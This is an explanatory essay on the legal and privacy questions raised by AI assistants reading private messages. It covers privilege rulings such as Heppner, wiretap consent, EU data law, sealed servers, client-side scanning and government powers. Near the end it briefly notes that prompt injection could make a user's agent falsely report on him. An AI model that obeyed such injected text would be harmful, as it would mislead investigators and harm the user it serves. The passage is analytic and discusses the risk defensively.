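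In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged (Rakoff, 2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to outline his defence. The FBI found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home, so the case did not involve a demand to Anthropic for the records.

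Rakoff gave three reasons:

1. Claude is not a lawyer.
2. The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities.
3. Heppner was not using Claude to get legal advice from a lawyer. His own lawyer had not told him to use it, and Claude says it can't give formal legal advice.

The judge added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyer, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. The judge also ruled that the work-product doctrine, which covers material people prepare for a lawsuit, did not protect the documents, because Heppner's lawyer had not requested them and they did not reveal the lawyer's strategy. The result might have been different if the lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

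Another court reached a different conclusion about work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in Michigan. The judge protected the AI materials of a woman representing herself, reasoning that AI programs are "tools, not persons" and that using one does not disclose anything to an opponent. The ruling came on the same day that Rakoff announced his decision in court, according to the law firm Proskauer.

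On 30 March 2026, a judge in Colorado also protected AI materials in *Morgan v. V2X*, according to Baker Botts' *AI On Trial* (2026). Archie Morgan, who was representing himself in a discrimination case, still had to name the AI tool he used. The judge also banned both sides from putting confidential information into any AI service unless its contract barred the provider from training on the data or disclosing it to others, and let users delete it. The judge recognised that this would exclude most consumer services and disadvantage people who could not afford business versions.

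These rulings conflict less than they appear to. Heppner had a lawyer and faced criminal charges, while the other two represented themselves in civil cases. Work-product protection is also harder to lose than privilege, because it usually survives when people show their preparations to someone other than their opponent.

In all three cases, people chose to give information to an AI tool. If Bob's assistant read his lawyer's messages through a permission he had forgotten, he could argue that he never chose to disclose the messages. He could also point out that lawyers and clients routinely use email services whose operators can read their messages. Rakoff's second reason would be much weaker if the assistant ran entirely on Bob's phone, because no outside company would receive the messages.

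### Does everyone in the chat have to agree?

US federal wiretap law generally allows someone to intercept a conversation if one participant agrees, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another wrong. So if one person in a chat lets an AI agent read it, that permission might be enough. California and about a dozen other states require everyone's consent in at least some circumstances, and California lets people sue for $5,000 per violation.

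Whether these laws cover an assistant depends partly on when it reads a message. Federal courts generally count it as interception only if the message is acquired during transmission, so an assistant that searches Bob's old messages probably isn't intercepting them. An assistant that copies every notification as it arrives comes closer, although the company could argue that the message had already reached his phone.

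Legal protection can also depend on whether the AI company is acting only as Bob's tool. In February 2025, a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed over Google software that businesses used to handle customer calls. The judge held that it was enough to allege that Google was able to use the calls to improve its AI models, whether or not it did so. Other judges have required evidence that a company actually used communications for its own purposes.

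Under the California judge's approach, an assistant that trains on messages would create more legal risk for its maker than one that runs on Bob's phone. Using a sealed server might also reduce that risk, because the company could argue that it can't read the messages and therefore can't use them.

Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* describes lawsuits alleging that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations and that Granola's notetaker joined video calls without participants knowing. Recording a live call is easier to describe as interception than reading a delivered message is, but the complaint is similar to Alice's because one person brought in an AI tool and the others never agreed.

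Knodel and colleagues examined the technology as well as US and EU law, and conclude that ignoring their recommendations on disclosure and consent carries both legal and security risks. In 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a settlement with Zoom over misleading claims about encryption. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for video meetings while keeping keys that could have given it access to the meetings.

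A messaging company could face a similar complaint if it promised end-to-end encryption while its own assistant uploaded messages by default. That would not help Alice much if the assistant came from another company, because that company had never promised her anything.

### What EU law says about Alice's consent

Alice has stronger arguments under EU law. The ePrivacy Directive requires EU countries to ban others from intercepting or storing messages without the consent of "the users concerned". The plural suggests that Bob's consent alone is not enough. But the rule mainly protects messages on their way to the recipient, so it is less clear how it applies to an assistant that reads them on Bob's phone after they arrive.

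The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also protects Alice after Bob receives her messages. Bob is usually exempt when he handles them for purely personal reasons, but a company that provides his assistant is not. If the company uses the messages for its own purposes, such as training a model, it needs a legal basis for using her data as well as his.

Without Alice's consent, the company might rely on its "legitimate interests", but it would have to show that using her message was necessary for those interests and that her rights did not outweigh them. Using a message that says "the test came back positive" would be harder to justify than using one about dinner, because the GDPR generally prohibits using health data unless a further exception applies. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which Alice did not give.

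A company that gets someone's personal data from another source normally has to tell that person, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Alice can also ask for a copy of her data and, in many cases, have it deleted. But to use these rights, she has to know which company has her message, and the company has to find her data in Bob's records.

In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, Matthew Green warns readers not to expect legal protection. He predicts that US companies will hide consent in their terms of service and jokes that European ones will invent another cookie banner. He may be too pessimistic about Europe, but showing terms or a banner to the person using the AI would not obtain consent from the people they exchange messages with.

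### Is a company responsible for chats it can't read?

When Meta announced Incognito Chat, its AI chat on sealed servers, Christakis and Swire summarised the legal advantage for the company as "no knowledge, no liability". Many lawsuits against AI companies depend on what a company knew or should have known. In April 2026, for example, people affected by a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, sued OpenAI, which Christakis and Swire say had controversially failed to refer the case to the police.

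Monitoring chats can therefore increase a company's legal risk, because the more carefully it looks for signs of danger, the more evidence there is that it knew about one. If Meta can't read a conversation, it has almost no record beyond the fact that someone made a request. It also can't give police or litigants a conversation it never stored in readable form.

Christakis and Swire recognise that the slogan overstates the protection. Plaintiffs could still argue that Meta should have known its product was dangerous. Meta trains the model and decides when its safety software should block an answer, so it could be responsible for a bad design without knowing what any particular user said. Christakis and Swire expect accountability to depend more on these design decisions and less on reviews of individual conversations.

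The objection is that this makes it harder to prevent harm or prove who caused it. A company that can't see a threat can't warn the police, and outside reviewers can't examine the conversations it missed. Evidence may also disappear. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI. If he had used a chat that vanished when he closed it, they might never have known what it contained.

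This is a serious drawback for chatbots that people confide in, but a weaker objection to summarizing encrypted messages on sealed servers, because WhatsApp already could not monitor those messages.

Christakis and Swire see the dispute as partly new, because the company runs one side of the conversation and its model writes text that the company can't inspect. But it also raises the familiar question of whether the benefit to investigators justifies weakening everyone's privacy. Police still have location records, metadata and unencrypted backups, which can help find a suspect but usually won't show what a chatbot told someone.

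### Could a government make an assistant search messages?

So far, the police have needed a company or a person to hand over messages. A government could instead require software on Bob's phone to look for illegal content and report it. This is called client-side scanning because the software checks messages on the user's device before encryption or after decryption.

The main argument for scanning messages on the phone is child protection. Companies that can read messages compare pictures with databases of known child sexual abuse images and report matches. The US clearing house for these reports received 20.5 million in 2024. End-to-end encryption prevents the messaging company from checking pictures this way on its servers. Supporters argue that scanning on the phone could find the same images without giving the company access to anyone's other messages. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson,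 two senior British intelligence officials, argued in 2022 that such systems could be worth pursuing with suitable safeguards.

Apple announced a scanner of this kind in 2021. It would have compared each photo with known abuse images before the photo was uploaded to iCloud, and alerted Apple's reviewers only after about 30 matches. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022 after strong criticism from security experts.

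Fourteen of those experts warned in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) that a government could add political material to the list of banned images, and that users would have difficulty checking what the scanner was looking for. Criminals could study the software on their own phones and alter pictures to avoid detection, or create harmless pictures that triggered false reports. The scanner would give hackers another way to get at private data. It would also search everyone's phone, whereas a warrant normally requires a reason to suspect someone.

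Looking for new images or for adults grooming children is harder than matching known pictures, because the software has to judge what a picture or conversation means. Suppose a scanner checks a billion messages, of which 1,000 are illegal. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will report 900 illegal messages and about a million innocent ones. Fewer than one in 1,000 reports would be correct. (These rates are only an illustration.)

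### Whom does an agent work for?

AI agents could make this kind of search much easier to demand. In January 2025, Green observed that governments had not yet imposed broad scanning partly because the software was hard to build and companies had resisted building it. A general-purpose agent would already be able to interpret Bob's messages, photos and notes. A government could ask it whether he had any abuse images, had written hate speech or was cheating on his taxes.

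Green argues that it wouldn't matter whether the agent ran on Bob's phone or on a sealed server. Either setup could keep the company from reading his messages, but the question would be "who is given access to talk to it". Officials could even present the search as good for privacy, because no police officer would read anything unless the agent reported a problem.

The technical defences don't address this risk. A sealed server can prove which program it is running, but that program could report users to the police. Green was describing a possible future, though, and had no example of a government questioning someone's agent in this way.

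An agent's answers would also be unreliable, because language models sometimes invent facts and an attacker might use prompt injection to make Bob's agent report something false about him. Investigators would need the original messages before they could responsibly act on an answer, so the search would be broader than its supporters might promise.

In the United States, a company that searches someone's data because the government requires it generally counts as acting for the government, so the Fourth Amendment applies. A general order to question everyone's agent would therefore face a strong constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court wrote in June 2026 that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". Officials might compare the agent to a drug-sniffing dog, because the Court held in 2005 that a sniff during a lawful traffic stop is not a search if it reveals only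 illegal drugs, but an agent has to read private messages to answer a question about them.

An order about one suspect is more plausible. In 2003, a federal appeals court considered whether the FBI could make a company eavesdrop through a car's built-in emergency assistance system. The judges accepted that wiretap law could require such a company to help, but they rejected the order because the eavesdropping stopped the emergency service from working, and the law required as little interference with the service as possible. A company whose AI agent could copy messages without disrupting its normal work might not have that defence.

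### What governments can already do

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but does not require them to search for it. If an AI company that can read Bob's chats counts as such a service, it may have to report any it finds there.

Courts in the EU can also order companies to produce stored messages. Since 18 August 2026, EU rules have let a court in one member state send such an order directly to many kinds of online service in another. Courts can generally order the content of messages only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison.

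In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging companies to detect child abuse material, including in encrypted chats. The European Parliament opposed applying this to end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a negotiating position that left out mandatory scanning. It wanted to keep allowing voluntary scanning and have the Commission later reconsider whether mandatory scanning was needed. These were negotiating positions and did not change the law.

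Without an exception, a messaging company that scans private messages risks breaking the secrecy rules in the EU's ePrivacy Directive. A temporary exception, which the EU had extended to 3 April 2026, allowed companies to scan but did not require them to.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 already gives the regulator Ofcom a broader power. Ofcom can require a messaging service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material in private messages. The government told Parliament that year that Ofcom could do so only if the scanning was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. The Act covers services that let users communicate with one another, so this power fits WhatsApp better than an assistant built into a phone.

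The UK's Investigatory Powers Act lets ministers, with a judge's approval, secretly require a company to be able to remove encryption it has applied. In 2025, after a reported demand for access to encrypted backups, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the UK. It is less settled whether ministers could use this law to make an AI assistant search for something.

| Power | Status | What it could mean for Alice's message |
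|---|---|---|
| Ordering a company to produce text it holds | In use | The AI company hands over its copy |
| Searching Bob's phone with a warrant | In use | Police read the original |
| Requiring a messaging service to scan in the UK | In law since 2023, with conditions | WhatsApp might have to check the message on a phone |
| Requiring messaging services to scan in the EU | Proposed in 2022, but absent from the Council's 2025 position | The same, if the EU adopted the original proposal |
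| Questioning everyone's AI agent | Feared | The agent searches the message and reports its conclusion |

How easily a company could carry out a secret order depends on where the model runs. On an ordinary server, the company could change the assistant's instructions or copy its logs without Bob's phone detecting anything. Changing the program on a sealed server would risk discovery through the public log. Changing a model on the phone would usually require an update that outsiders could examine. A government could still pass a law that openly required such a change.
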